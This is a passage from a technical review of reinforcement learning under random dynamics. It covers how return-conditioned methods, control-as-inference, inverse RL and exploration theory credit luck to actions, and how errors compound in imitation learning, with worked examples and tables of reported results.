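Paster and colleagues keep supervised learning but change which outcomes the policy is asked to achieve. They prove that, with unlimited data, a policy reliably achieves a requested outcome exactly when that outcome gives no information about the next states beyond what the earlier states and actions provide. A return of 1 from a gamble violates this condition because it reveals how the gamble turned out.

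Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. A network sorts the logged episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next states.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and the cluster's average return, instead of the return that the episode happened to get.

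In the gambling example, a good clustering groups episodes by the option chosen. The safe option then has the label 1 and the gamble that sometimes pays 1 has the label −2.5, so requesting 1 always leads to the safe option.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a dynamic programming method designed to underestimate the value of actions missing from the log. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The log includes a player who always uses that column and so can win when the opponent doesn't block it. In their version of 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, the player receives a reward of 1 for creating a 128 tile. The table gives the best average return for each method.

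| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (at most 0.20 in the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues put the best possible score at 1 in all three tasks, so nearly all of the Decision Transformer's shortfall is avoidable. They report two inconsistent scores for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. ESPER beats both, but it is unclear whether the Decision Transformer did better or worse than CQL. In 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all five million logged steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve it, as expected if its errors come from luck rather than too little data.

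ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the next states, and its two competing networks can be difficult to train. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, add that it doesn't account for random rewards. In the two-action example, all the luck is in the reward, so clusters that separate wins from losses could pass ESPER's test. Yang and colleagues also point out that ESPER gives two clusters with the same average return the same label, even if they contain very different behaviour. For example, passing an obstacle on the left might earn the same return as passing it on the right, and a policy that blends the two could hit the obstacle.

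### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues address both problems by conditioning the policy on a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. They require z to have zero mutual information with each reward and each next state, given the history and the current action, so knowing z doesn't help to predict either. Because z can still help to predict the actions, it can represent a way of behaving but not the luck that accompanied it.

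Training enforces the constraint only approximately. A second network learns to use z to distinguish the actual reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and training penalises any z that makes this easier. To choose a behaviour, the program samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. The policy's true expected return equals that estimate if the constraint holds exactly, the data match the environment, and the networks make no errors.

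Yang and colleagues tested the method at several noise levels, starting with the two-action example, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and 1,000 logged choices. Return-conditioned learning and filtered cloning gave the two actions equal probability at every level, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible reward. The avoidable loss from choosing the actions equally often is 0.5 − ε, so it grows as noise falls. Less noise makes rewards more predictable, but it also makes the good action rarer in this test, because that action's share of the log equals ε, and the two effects cancel.

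The second test was FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways instead of moving in the intended direction. Yang and colleagues varied the chance of slipping both in the log and in the test, and lowered the quality of the log by mixing in random actions:

| Rate of random actions in the log | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | The Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control performed similarly |
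| 50% | Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipping |
| 70% | The Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well |

The pattern fits the theorem, since random actions make successful episodes rarer and so reduce α. The third test added Gaussian noise to the actions of simulated robots, again both in the logged data and during evaluation. Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder robots, such as a humanoid. A related method that limits all information about the future, without separating actions from luck, also helped on many of these tasks but was sensitive to how strict the limit was.

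*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may also be luck, because the opponent may just have been weak. To correct for this, an earlier method replaces the logged return with the return against the strongest opponent, but this calculation is accurate only if the game is otherwise deterministic. The paper's method, CART, adds a value function to handle random transitions.

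### Learning in repeated rounds

Collecting new data may correct some of these errors. Suppose the learner in the two-action example gathers new episodes with its current policy after each round and always requests a win. Each round multiplies the odds of the good action by 0.99/0.01 = 99, so its probability rises from 1% to 50%, then 99%, then 99.99%. In longer tasks, each round also changes which states the policy visits, and the effect of repeated rounds is harder to predict.

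Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, analysed such repeated learning, assuming finitely many states and actions and unlimited data. The policy receives a command to reach a goal in a given number of steps. After each round, the learner trains on the episodes as if whatever each one achieved had been its command. The analysis also covers goal-conditioned supervised learning, which does this with target states, and the Online Decision Transformer. An ordinary Decision Transformer corresponds roughly to a single round.

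If the world is deterministic and the initial policy tries every action with some probability, the policy is optimal on the relevant states and commands after the first round. Štrupl and colleagues prove that a tiny amount of randomness can't ruin this after any fixed number of rounds, because the probability of reaching the goal changes continuously as the dynamics approach determinism.

The policy itself can still change abruptly. When two actions both reach the goal, a tiny change in the noise can switch the policy from one to the other. This does little harm because either action works.

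The two-action example shows the same continuity. If the good action's share of the log stays at 1%, the policy picks it 50% of the time at ε = 0.01, 91% at ε = 0.001 and 99% at ε = 0.0001. The loss becomes negligible once ε is much smaller than the good action's share. The bandit test of Yang and colleagues reduces ε and that share together, so the loss remains.

Continuity can fail when transitions are random. Štrupl and colleagues give examples where some transitions have a probability of exactly zero and an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities causes a large change in the chance of reaching the goal. An engineer therefore can't assume that repeating the training in a slightly different random simulator would produce a policy that performs similarly. The problem doesn't occur when every transition has a positive probability.

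Štrupl and colleagues prove continuity near determinism, in the limit of infinitely many rounds, for two cases. In the first, the initial states and commands include all the relevant ones. In the second, every relevant pair of state and command has a single best action. The general case remains open. If the learner mixes a fixed share of random actions into each new policy, the result holds without these conditions, and the policy is nearly optimal when both the noise and the share of random actions are small.

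### Tests on noisy walking robots

A robot's motor noise is usually continuous, so the finite-state results don't apply directly. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on three simulated walking robots. At each step they added Gaussian noise to the action with a set probability. The probability and the noise's standard deviation were both 0.25 in the moderate setting and 0.5 in the severe setting.

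With good training data and moderate noise, all three methods lost a similar share of their score. With poorer data and severe noise, CQL held up better than the other two. These results provide little evidence about learning from lucky outcomes, because noise was present only in the test. The training logs came from deterministic simulations and contained no lucky episodes. The drop in score reflects the unavoidable effect of noise and how well each policy handled the unfamiliar states it reached.

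In *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025) used logs and tests with random dynamics at two noise levels. They didn't test a return-conditioned policy, but they included two similarly optimistic planners, the Trajectory Transformer and the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP). Both search a learned model for a sequence with a high predicted return, and that sequence can include favourable random events as well as good actions.

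L-MAP, the paper's own method, assigns codes to short blocks of actions without using the return, so the same actions in the same state get the same code however lucky the outcome was. It then averages over several sampled outcomes of each block. The table shows the methods' average scores for two robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, over three kinds of log.

| Method | No added noise | Moderate noise | High noise |
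|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | 88 | 48 | 44 |
| TAP | 77 | 50 | 55 |
| CQL | 86 | 63 | 60 |
| L-MAP | 90 | 69 | 69 |

Without noise, the Trajectory Transformer scores about the same as CQL, but it scores about 15 points lower at both noise levels. CQL had the same noise and data, so at least those 15 points of loss are avoidable. The methods that average over outcomes did best, as the theory predicts, although the planners also differ in other ways that could contribute to the gap. Each noise level has its own logs, so the drop in scores from one column to the next reflects differences in the data as well as noise.

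## Which other guarantees assume nearly deterministic dynamics?

The equations of two older families of methods contain the same error as return-conditioned learning: they credit actions for results that came from good luck. Some theories of exploration instead need determinism because they assume that a fixed sequence of actions always leads to the same state.

### Control as probabilistic inference

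Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, turns the search for a good policy into a probability problem. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. He then derives the policy by computing how likely each action is, given that every step was optimal. Rewards must be at most 0 because a probability can't exceed 1, but in episodes of fixed length, subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing the policy.

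If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a whole episode, given that every step was optimal, is proportional to

[P(s₁) · product of all P(s′ | s, a)] · exp(total reward).

In a deterministic world with a fixed start, the start and transition probabilities contribute the same factor to every possible episode, so the most probable episode given success is the one with the highest reward. With random transitions, conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Bad outcomes make later success less likely, so the inference underestimates how often they occur.

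The effect appears in the equation for Q. Let β(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal after action a in state s. It equals exp(r) times the average of β(s′) over the possible next states. Taking logarithms, with Q = log β(s, a) and V = log β(s), gives

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)].

The logarithm and the exponential cancel when only one next state is possible, leaving the usual r + V(s′). When several are possible, the exponential gives most of the weight to the one with the highest value.

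For example, suppose a safe action is worth 4, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. The gamble's expected value is 1, but the equation gives

log(0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9 · e⁰) ≈ 7.7.

Conditioning on the gamble and later success raises the inferred chance of winning from 10% to 99.96%. The equation gives almost exactly 10 − log 10, or about 7.7, as if the policy could choose to win by giving up 2.3 in reward. The losing outcome hardly affects this value. If the reward for losing were −1,000, the equation would still give 7.7, while the expected value would be −899.

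Levine's correction is to hold the starting state and transition probabilities at their true values and let the inference change only the policy. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces an exact probability distribution with the closest one of a restricted kind. The best policy then maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus for varying its actions, and the equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a.

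As in ordinary dynamic programming, the maximum, here a soft one, now applies only to actions. Under both equations, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q:

| Equation for Q | Value of the gamble | Chance of gambling | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + log E[exp V(s′)] | 7.7 | 98% | 1.07 |
| r + E[V(s′)] | 1.0 | 5% | 3.86 |

The remaining 5% comes from the entropy bonus. Dividing all rewards by a temperature below 1 reduces the bonus's influence, so the corrected policy approaches the ordinary optimum. Without the correction, a lower temperature makes the optimism worse, and at a temperature of 0.1 the gamble's value rises to 9.8 in the original units.

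The error can be large even when the noise is small. In the earlier cliff example, the detour is the better route once the chance of slipping, q, exceeds 0.34% per step. Falls add almost nothing to the average of the exponentials, so the uncorrected equation gives the cliff path a value of about −12 + 12 · log(1 − q), compared with −16 for the detour. The cliff path therefore keeps the higher value until q reaches 28%, when 98% of walks along the cliff end in a fall.

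Small continuous noise does less damage if the value changes smoothly. The optimism added at each step is then about half the variance of V(s′), so a standard deviation of 0.1 in the next state's value adds only 0.005. This variance is a more useful measure than ε for motor jitter.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. Many rewards fit the same behaviour. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the explanations. The learner describes each path by features, such as whether the robot crashed, and considers all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features. It picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the match. This gives the path formula

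P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)),

where R is a weighted sum of the features and the weights are the inferred reward.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the formula describes a demonstrator who follows the corrected equation above, provided that the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. The obvious extension to random transitions is to multiply the formula by the probability of each transition. But then, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the demonstrator appears to be maximising

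R(path) + Σ log P(s′ | s, a).

The second term describes the world, but the formula treats it as part of the demonstrator's goal. Gleave and Toyer call it a "log cost" that the modelled demonstrator can incur to choose a better outcome.

A variation on their example shows how this affects the inferred reward. A robot can take a route that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a crash. The goal is worth 1 and a crash −8, so the shortcut's expected value is −3.5. A demonstrator who follows the corrected equation takes the shortcut by mistake 1.1% of the time and so crashes in 0.55% of episodes.

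Suppose a learner is given the goal's value of 1 and fits the crash penalty with the extended path formula. A successful shortcut and the sure route both end at the goal, and the shortcut works half the time, so the formula makes a successful shortcut half as likely as the sure route, whatever the penalty. It therefore predicts that about a third of all episodes are successful shortcuts. To match the demonstrator's crash rate, the learner has to set the penalty at 3.1 instead of 8. A policy trained on that reward with the corrected equation takes the shortcut 11% of the time and crashes about ten times as often as the demonstrator.

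The fitted penalty can also be too large. In the algorithm that Osa and colleagues give for the 2008 method, the path formula supplies only the action probabilities, and the true dynamics determine how often each state occurs. With this algorithm, no penalty in this example can bring the shortcut's predicted share below one third or the predicted crash rate below one sixth. The demonstrator crashes far less often, so fitting increases the penalty without limit.

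Ziebart later fixed the problem by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a path comes partly from the choice of actions and partly from the random transitions, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. The shortcut's 50% chance of crashing adds log 2, or 0.69, even though the demonstrator doesn't control whether the crash happens. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the demonstrator has seen so far. Maximising it gives the corrected equation, Q = r + E[V(s′)], and with enough demonstrations the learner recovers the true penalty of 8 in the example.

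The causal version needs the transition probabilities to calculate that average, and these are rarely known for large systems. Gleave and Toyer explain that guided cost learning, a method that scales to simulated robots, avoids needing them by returning to the path formula and assuming deterministic dynamics. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour, can start from causal entropy, but many of its main results also hold only in deterministic environments.

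### Exploring with fixed action sequences

Exploration theory studies how many episodes a learner needs to discover everything relevant. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) considers learners that observe the world through a camera. An agent walking past a pond sees moving ducks and changing light, but only its own position matters to the task. The amount of data it needs should depend on the number of relevant states, S, and not on the number of possible images.

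Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), works forwards one time step at a time:

1. It takes a list with one action sequence for each relevant state reachable at the previous step, and extends every sequence by every possible action.
2. It plays randomly chosen sequences from the new list open-loop and records the image at the end of each.
3. It trains a classifier to identify from the image which sequence produced it.
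4. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they probably lead to the same relevant state, so PPE deletes one of them.

This method needs open-loop action sequences. A policy that reacted to images might react to the ducks in them, and the ducks would then contain information about which actions the policy took. The classifier could use the ducks to tell images apart, instead of the agent's position. But an open-loop sequence can represent a state only if it nearly always leads to that state, so departures from deterministic dynamics must be rare over the whole sequence, not just at each step.

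Efroni and colleagues require η ≤ 1/(4SH), where S is the number of relevant states and H is the number of steps per episode. Here η is the sum of the absolute differences between the true next-state probabilities and those of a deterministic model, which is twice the probability of departing from the standard outcome. With 100 relevant states and 50 steps, the condition allows one departure in 40,000 steps, or about one affected episode in 800. The number of episodes PPE needs then grows as S²A²H, apart from logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. With high probability, PPE finds an action sequence for each relevant state whose probability of reaching that state is within ηH of the best any policy could achieve.

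The proof uses the condition at the step where PPE decides which sequences to delete. Let N be the number of sequences on the extended list, and let the gap between two sequences be the average difference between the probabilities that an ideal classifier gives them. Efroni and colleagues show that the gap is at most ηHS/N if the sequences lead to the same state in the deterministic model, and at least 2(1 − 2ηH)/N if they don't. Under their condition, these bounds become 1/(4N) and 1/N, which differ enough for PPE to distinguish the two cases despite errors from limited data.

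The factor S in the condition seems unnecessary for this step. If two sequences each reach the same state with probability at least 1 − ηH, each sequence has probability at most ηH of ending in any other state, so their outcome probabilities differ by at most 2ηH in total, however many states there are. The published proof allows a difference of ηH for each state. With the tighter bound, η ≤ 1/(8H) is enough, which for 50 steps allows one departure in 800 instead of one in 40,000.

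PPE's experiments don show how much noise it can tolerate, because the relevant dynamics were deterministic. One task was a combination lock with ten actions, where a wrong choice leads to a dead end. PPE learned to earn at least half the best possible reward at every length tested, from 5 to 40 steps. PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy's action probabilities by trial and error, failed even at 5 steps. With an exploration bonus, it succeeded only at 5 and 10 steps.

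Efroni and colleagues left the case of general random transitions open. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) lists later algorithms that allow such transitions in the same or related settings. The paper's own algorithm, which learns from one continuous run without resets, again assumes that the relevant dynamics are nearly deterministic.

### Randomness that actions don't affect

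Another approach allows plenty of randomness but requires that it come from outside. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop whose next stock level is

max(stock + order − demand, 0).

Demand is random, but once it is known, the next stock level is certain. If the shop records demand, it can calculate what any other order would have led to that day. The same could work for a motor with additive noise, if a sensor measures each error and engineers know how the machine responds to the executed action.

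Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove that this structure makes learning more efficient. The leading terms of their bounds on reward lost during learning depend on the number of outside states, but not on the number of states that the actions influence. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid dependence on the number of outside states. These results require that actions don't affect the outside part, so a motor whose errors grow with the size of its commands qualifies only if the proportional error, δ, is independent of the command.

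Exactly deterministic transitions are still a common assumption in current theory. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) allows random rewards and starting states but not random transitions. This assumption reduces computation because the algorithm can find which directions in its feature space matter without solving the difficult optimisation problems that earlier methods required.

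### The effective horizon

Worst-case theory predicts that random exploration needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task, yet practical algorithms often succeed with random exploration. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan proposed an explanation for deterministic environments. In many of them, a learner can find an optimal policy by estimating the value of each action as if all later actions were random, then picking the action with the highest value. In others, it needs to look only a few steps ahead before assuming random actions.

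The GORP algorithm tries every short sequence of k actions from the current point, follows each with random actions, and averages the returns for each sequence. It fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeats the process at the next step, building an open-loop plan. This works only if replaying the fixed actions always leads to the same state.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extend the explanation to random transitions. Let Q¹ be the value of each action if all later actions are random. Each further step of dynamic programming replaces the next random action with the best one, giving Q², Q³ and so on. If always choosing the action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal, the effective horizon for that k is

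k + log_A(1/Δ²),

where A is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest difference in Qᵏ between a best action and the next best, over all states and steps. The effective horizon is the lowest such number over all k. The amount of data needed grows as A to this power, or Aᵏ/Δ². With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, four actions, k = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that factor is 400, while there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 actions. A single state with two nearly equal actions can make Δ tiny, however, and the bound useless.

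The new algorithm, SQIRL, changes two parts of GORP. Because SQIRL may never see the same state twice, it trains a neural network to predict the average return from each state and action instead of averaging over repeated visits. It also replaces the comparison of fixed action sequences with a few steps of dynamic programming, which makes the policy closed-loop, so later actions can depend on the state. The guarantee no longer requires deterministic dynamics, but the network must predict accurately on states like those in its training data.

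To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues added sticky actions with a 25% repeat probability to 155 deterministic environments. These environments are small enough for a computer to calculate J*_σ, the best possible return under the noise. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest Q¹ achieved at least 95% of J*_σ. They then trained four algorithms for 5 million steps in each environment. The fourth, DQN, is a standard algorithm that learns Q with a neural network.

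| Algorithm | Environments solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. In the environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between their training steps was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. SQIRL did better than both PPO and DQN in three of six full-length Atari games and worse than both in two. These results support the idea that the standard algorithms succeed where looking a few steps ahead is enough. GORP's 26 successes show that an open-loop plan can sometimes be optimal even with sticky actions.

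The counts warrant some caution because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL separately for each environment but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They also counted an algorithm as successful once its average return over 100 test episodes reached the best possible expected return. They tested every 10,000 steps, so a slightly suboptimal policy had up to 500 chances to pass by luck.

### Necessary, convenient and testable assumptions

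Some of these assumptions are needed for a method to be correct, while others only make a proof or a computation easier. Engineers can test some of them on their own systems.

| Assumption | Role | Test in a given system |
|---|---|---|
| One next state per action, in the uncorrected equation and the path formula | Needed for correctness | Compare log E[exp V(s′)] with E[V(s′)] over repeated trials |
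| An action sequence nearly always reaches the same state, in PPE | Needed for correctness | Replay sequences and count departures |
| The factor S in PPE's condition | Simplifies the proof | None needed |
| Deterministic transitions in the 2026 linear algorithm | Makes computation efficient | Repeat actions from the same state |
| Deterministic transitions in the effective-horizon theory | Simplified the original analysis; SQIRL removes it | None needed |

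More data can't fix a violation of the first assumption, just as it can't fix return-conditioned learning. Some analyses of imitation learning also assume deterministic dynamics.

Testing for rare departures takes many trials. If n repetitions of an action show no departure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in 40,000 takes about 120,000 repetitions for every state and action, or 48 million in a system with 100 states and four actions. The looser limit of one in 800 takes about 2,400 repetitions for every state and action. Comparing the two averages of V takes fewer trials but can miss rare disasters. At the cliff's critical slip rate of 0.34%, 100 repetitions of a step would include no slip about 71% of the time.

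## Why do small action errors grow in imitation learning, and what does noise add?

Plain behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so it can't credit an action for a reward that came from chance, but it learns only from the states the expert visited. A small mistake puts the system in a slightly unfamiliar state, where the policy is less accurate and makes a larger mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. Santana lists random dynamics among the causes, because a chance event can move the system away from the states the expert visited, just as the policy's own mistakes can.

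### Counting mistakes

Suppose first that actions are discrete, like joystick moves, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. On the states the expert visits, the imitator (the learned policy) picks a different action from the expert with average probability m per step. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the imitator's expected total reward over H steps is then at most about mH² below the expert's.

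The proof uses the earlier argument for replaced actions, with the imitator's mistakes in place of the noise, and it also holds when transitions are random. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that some environments with only three states reach this bound.

A standard remedy is DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retrains. Its bound replaces one factor of H with the largest increase in total loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. This increase is small when the system recovers quickly.

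Foster and colleagues show that cloning can do better even without further help from the expert, if it trains with the logarithmic loss. This loss adds up, over all steps, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the imitator's shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is 8.5% of R, whether an episode lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

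The proof uses the probability that expert and imitator disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they behave identically until they first disagree. The analysis can therefore switch from the expert's states to the imitator's without loosening the bound. The logarithmic loss controls this whole-episode probability directly, so the proof does not have to bound the error at each step and multiply by H.

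The result holds only if the expert is deterministic and is among the candidate policies, which must use the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own policy, log |Π| grows with the horizon H, and the shortfall again grows quadratically with H. For random experts, the shortfall generally shrinks only as 1/√n. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the horizon.

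### Why continuous actions need a different measure

Suppose the expert moves the cart by −x and the imitator moves it by −x + 0.001 cm. Their actions are almost identical but differ at every step, so m is 1 and both guarantees are vacuous.

When actions are continuous, more data makes a learned policy's errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider learning an unknown function with slope at most 1 from n exact samples. The typical error falls as 1/n, but the chance of predicting a new value exactly stays at 0.

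A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on the size of the action errors and on what the system does with them. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, derive one that allows random transitions. Let G be a limit on how much one step under the imitator can multiply the difference between two states, and let γ be the discount factor. If γG is below 1, the loss is at most proportional to the average action error. Otherwise, the guarantee falls only as the error raised to a power below

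log(1/γ)/log G.

For G = 1.15 and γ = 0.9, this power is about 0.75, so making the error ten times smaller improves the guarantee by a factor of less than six. Maran and colleagues prove that no better power is possible in general. Discounting hides part of the problem here because it gives little weight to late steps, when errors have grown most.

### Incremental stability

Control theory has a condition under which errors fade. Take two runs of the same system with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any starting states and commands,

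‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C · Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, summed over k = 1, …, t.

The effects of a difference in the starting state and of each difference in the commands shrink by a factor ρ per step. C allows for a temporary increase in these effects before they shrink.

The condition can apply to the uncontrolled system or to the loop of a system and its policy. For the loop, u in the condition stands for any input added to the policy's command. The earlier system x′ = 1.1x + u is unstable without control, but the policy u = −0.70x makes a stable loop with ρ = 0.40. Robot arms are often stable even before the learned policy acts. As Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a policy often commands only a target position, which a fast built-in controller then tracks.

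If the imitator's loop is stable, the imitator's loss is at most a constant times its total action error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on H. But the imitator's loop can be unstable even when the expert's is stable.

### Lower bounds for smooth imitators

Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that look easy because the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the system is incrementally stable both without control and under the expert. From n demonstrations, a learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's states with an error of about n^(−s/k), where k is the number of inputs to an unknown function and s is its degree of smoothness.

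They prove that any learner that returns a simple policy still does badly on at least one of these tasks. "Simple" means that the policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. The loss is at least a constant times the smaller of

1.05ᴴ · n^(−s/k)

and a cap that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. At 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. If the action error falls as 1/√n, offsetting that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

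The theorem constrains the policy but not how it is trained, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, as well as inverse reinforcement learning that runs no further trials. It assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, because a learner that knew them could consider only policies that make the loop stable.

If the uncontrolled system may be unstable, every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can fail, even if the learned policy uses memory, randomness or abrupt changes in action. The loss is then at least a constant times the smaller of 2ᴴ · n^(−s/k) and 1. The proof applies only when the state has many dimensions, at least 37 for a 50-step episode.

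### The two-systems argument

The result for stable systems rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two parts, x₁ and x₂. With one choice of the construction's parameter, x₁ follows

- System A: x₁′ = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
- System B: x₁′ = −0.94x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁

System A is stable without control despite the factor of 1.25, because x₁ also drives x₂, which pushes x₁ back.

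Half of the demonstrations start with x₁ = 0. In both systems, the expert commands u₁ = −0.375x₂, which keeps x₁ at 0. A smooth imitator that copies this command must behave near the origin like

u₁ = −0.375x₂ + ax₁,

and the demonstrations say nothing about a. Substituting this command leaves x₁′ = (1.25 + a)x₁ in system A and x₁′ = (−0.94 + a)x₁ in system B. For errors to shrink in both, both factors would have to lie between −1 and 1, but they are 2.19 apart. Even the best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes errors grow by about 9% per step.

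Both systems would be stable with no command. But the imitator copies the expert's response to x₂, which cancels the push that kept system A stable, and doesn't learn the response to x₁ that should replace that push.

The first error arises in the other half of the demonstrations, which start in a different region. The expert uses a complicated function of the state to bring the system from there to 0 in one step. The imitator only approximates this function, so it leaves a small error x₁, which then grows. The expert never leaves this error, so the demonstrations don't show how to correct it.

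Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version with 8,192 demonstrations. They measured how far the state moved in the direction where the expert stays at 0, over episodes of up to 32 steps. As training progressed, the cloned policy's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose when the policy controlled the system. Purely random commands, with a standard deviation of about 0.41, caused larger errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate, and in the end random commands outperformed every learned policy.

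Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary behavior cloning. Executing blocks of actions open-loop, without responding to new observations during a block, helped further. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that a common argument for long blocks is that they reduce compounding error.

These are worst-case results for specially built tasks, so they don't conflict with the walker test, in which longer episodes did no harm. But they show that low error on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee good control, even in a stable system.

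### What persistent noise does to the loop

All of these lower bounds assume deterministic dynamics, meaning that the next state is exactly f(x, u). The only randomness comes from the starting state and any randomness in the policy. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, which *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) describes as a simplification that also fits the standard definitions of stability. The theorems therefore don't directly cover a motor that makes a new random error at every step, though the stability formula does.

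Run the same policy twice from the same start, once with exact commands and once with a disturbance of size at most w at every step. If the policy's loop is stable, the formula limits the difference between the two runs to

Cw(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cw/(1 − ρ).

With C = 1, the limit on the deviation is 10w at ρ = 0.9 and 100w at ρ = 0.99. Persistent noise therefore causes a lasting but limited deviation, which reaches the limit only if all the disturbances push in the same direction. In a one-dimensional linear loop with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the state settles at σ/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3σ at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at ρ = 0.99.

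The table shows the deviation after 100 steps in linear loops that multiply every error by a fixed factor.

| Factor per step | From a single initial error of 1 | From disturbances of 1, all in the same direction | Standard deviation from independent noise with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 63 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 131 | 2,610 | 411 |

When the factor is 0.99, the deviation is still well below its limit of 100 after 100 steps, so a short test underestimates the effect of noise on a control loop that recovers slowly.

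An unstable loop can also look fine in a noise-free test. If good training data reduce the imitator's initial error to 0.0001, 5% growth per step brings it to only 0.013 after 100 steps. Over the same 100 steps, noise with σ = 0.01 produces a standard deviation of 4.1. More demonstrations of the same kind would reduce the initial error further, but not the noise. In systems A and B, the right expert response makes the growth factor 0, so noise added to x₁ leaves a deviation of only σ, and almost all of the imitator's deviation is therefore avoidable.

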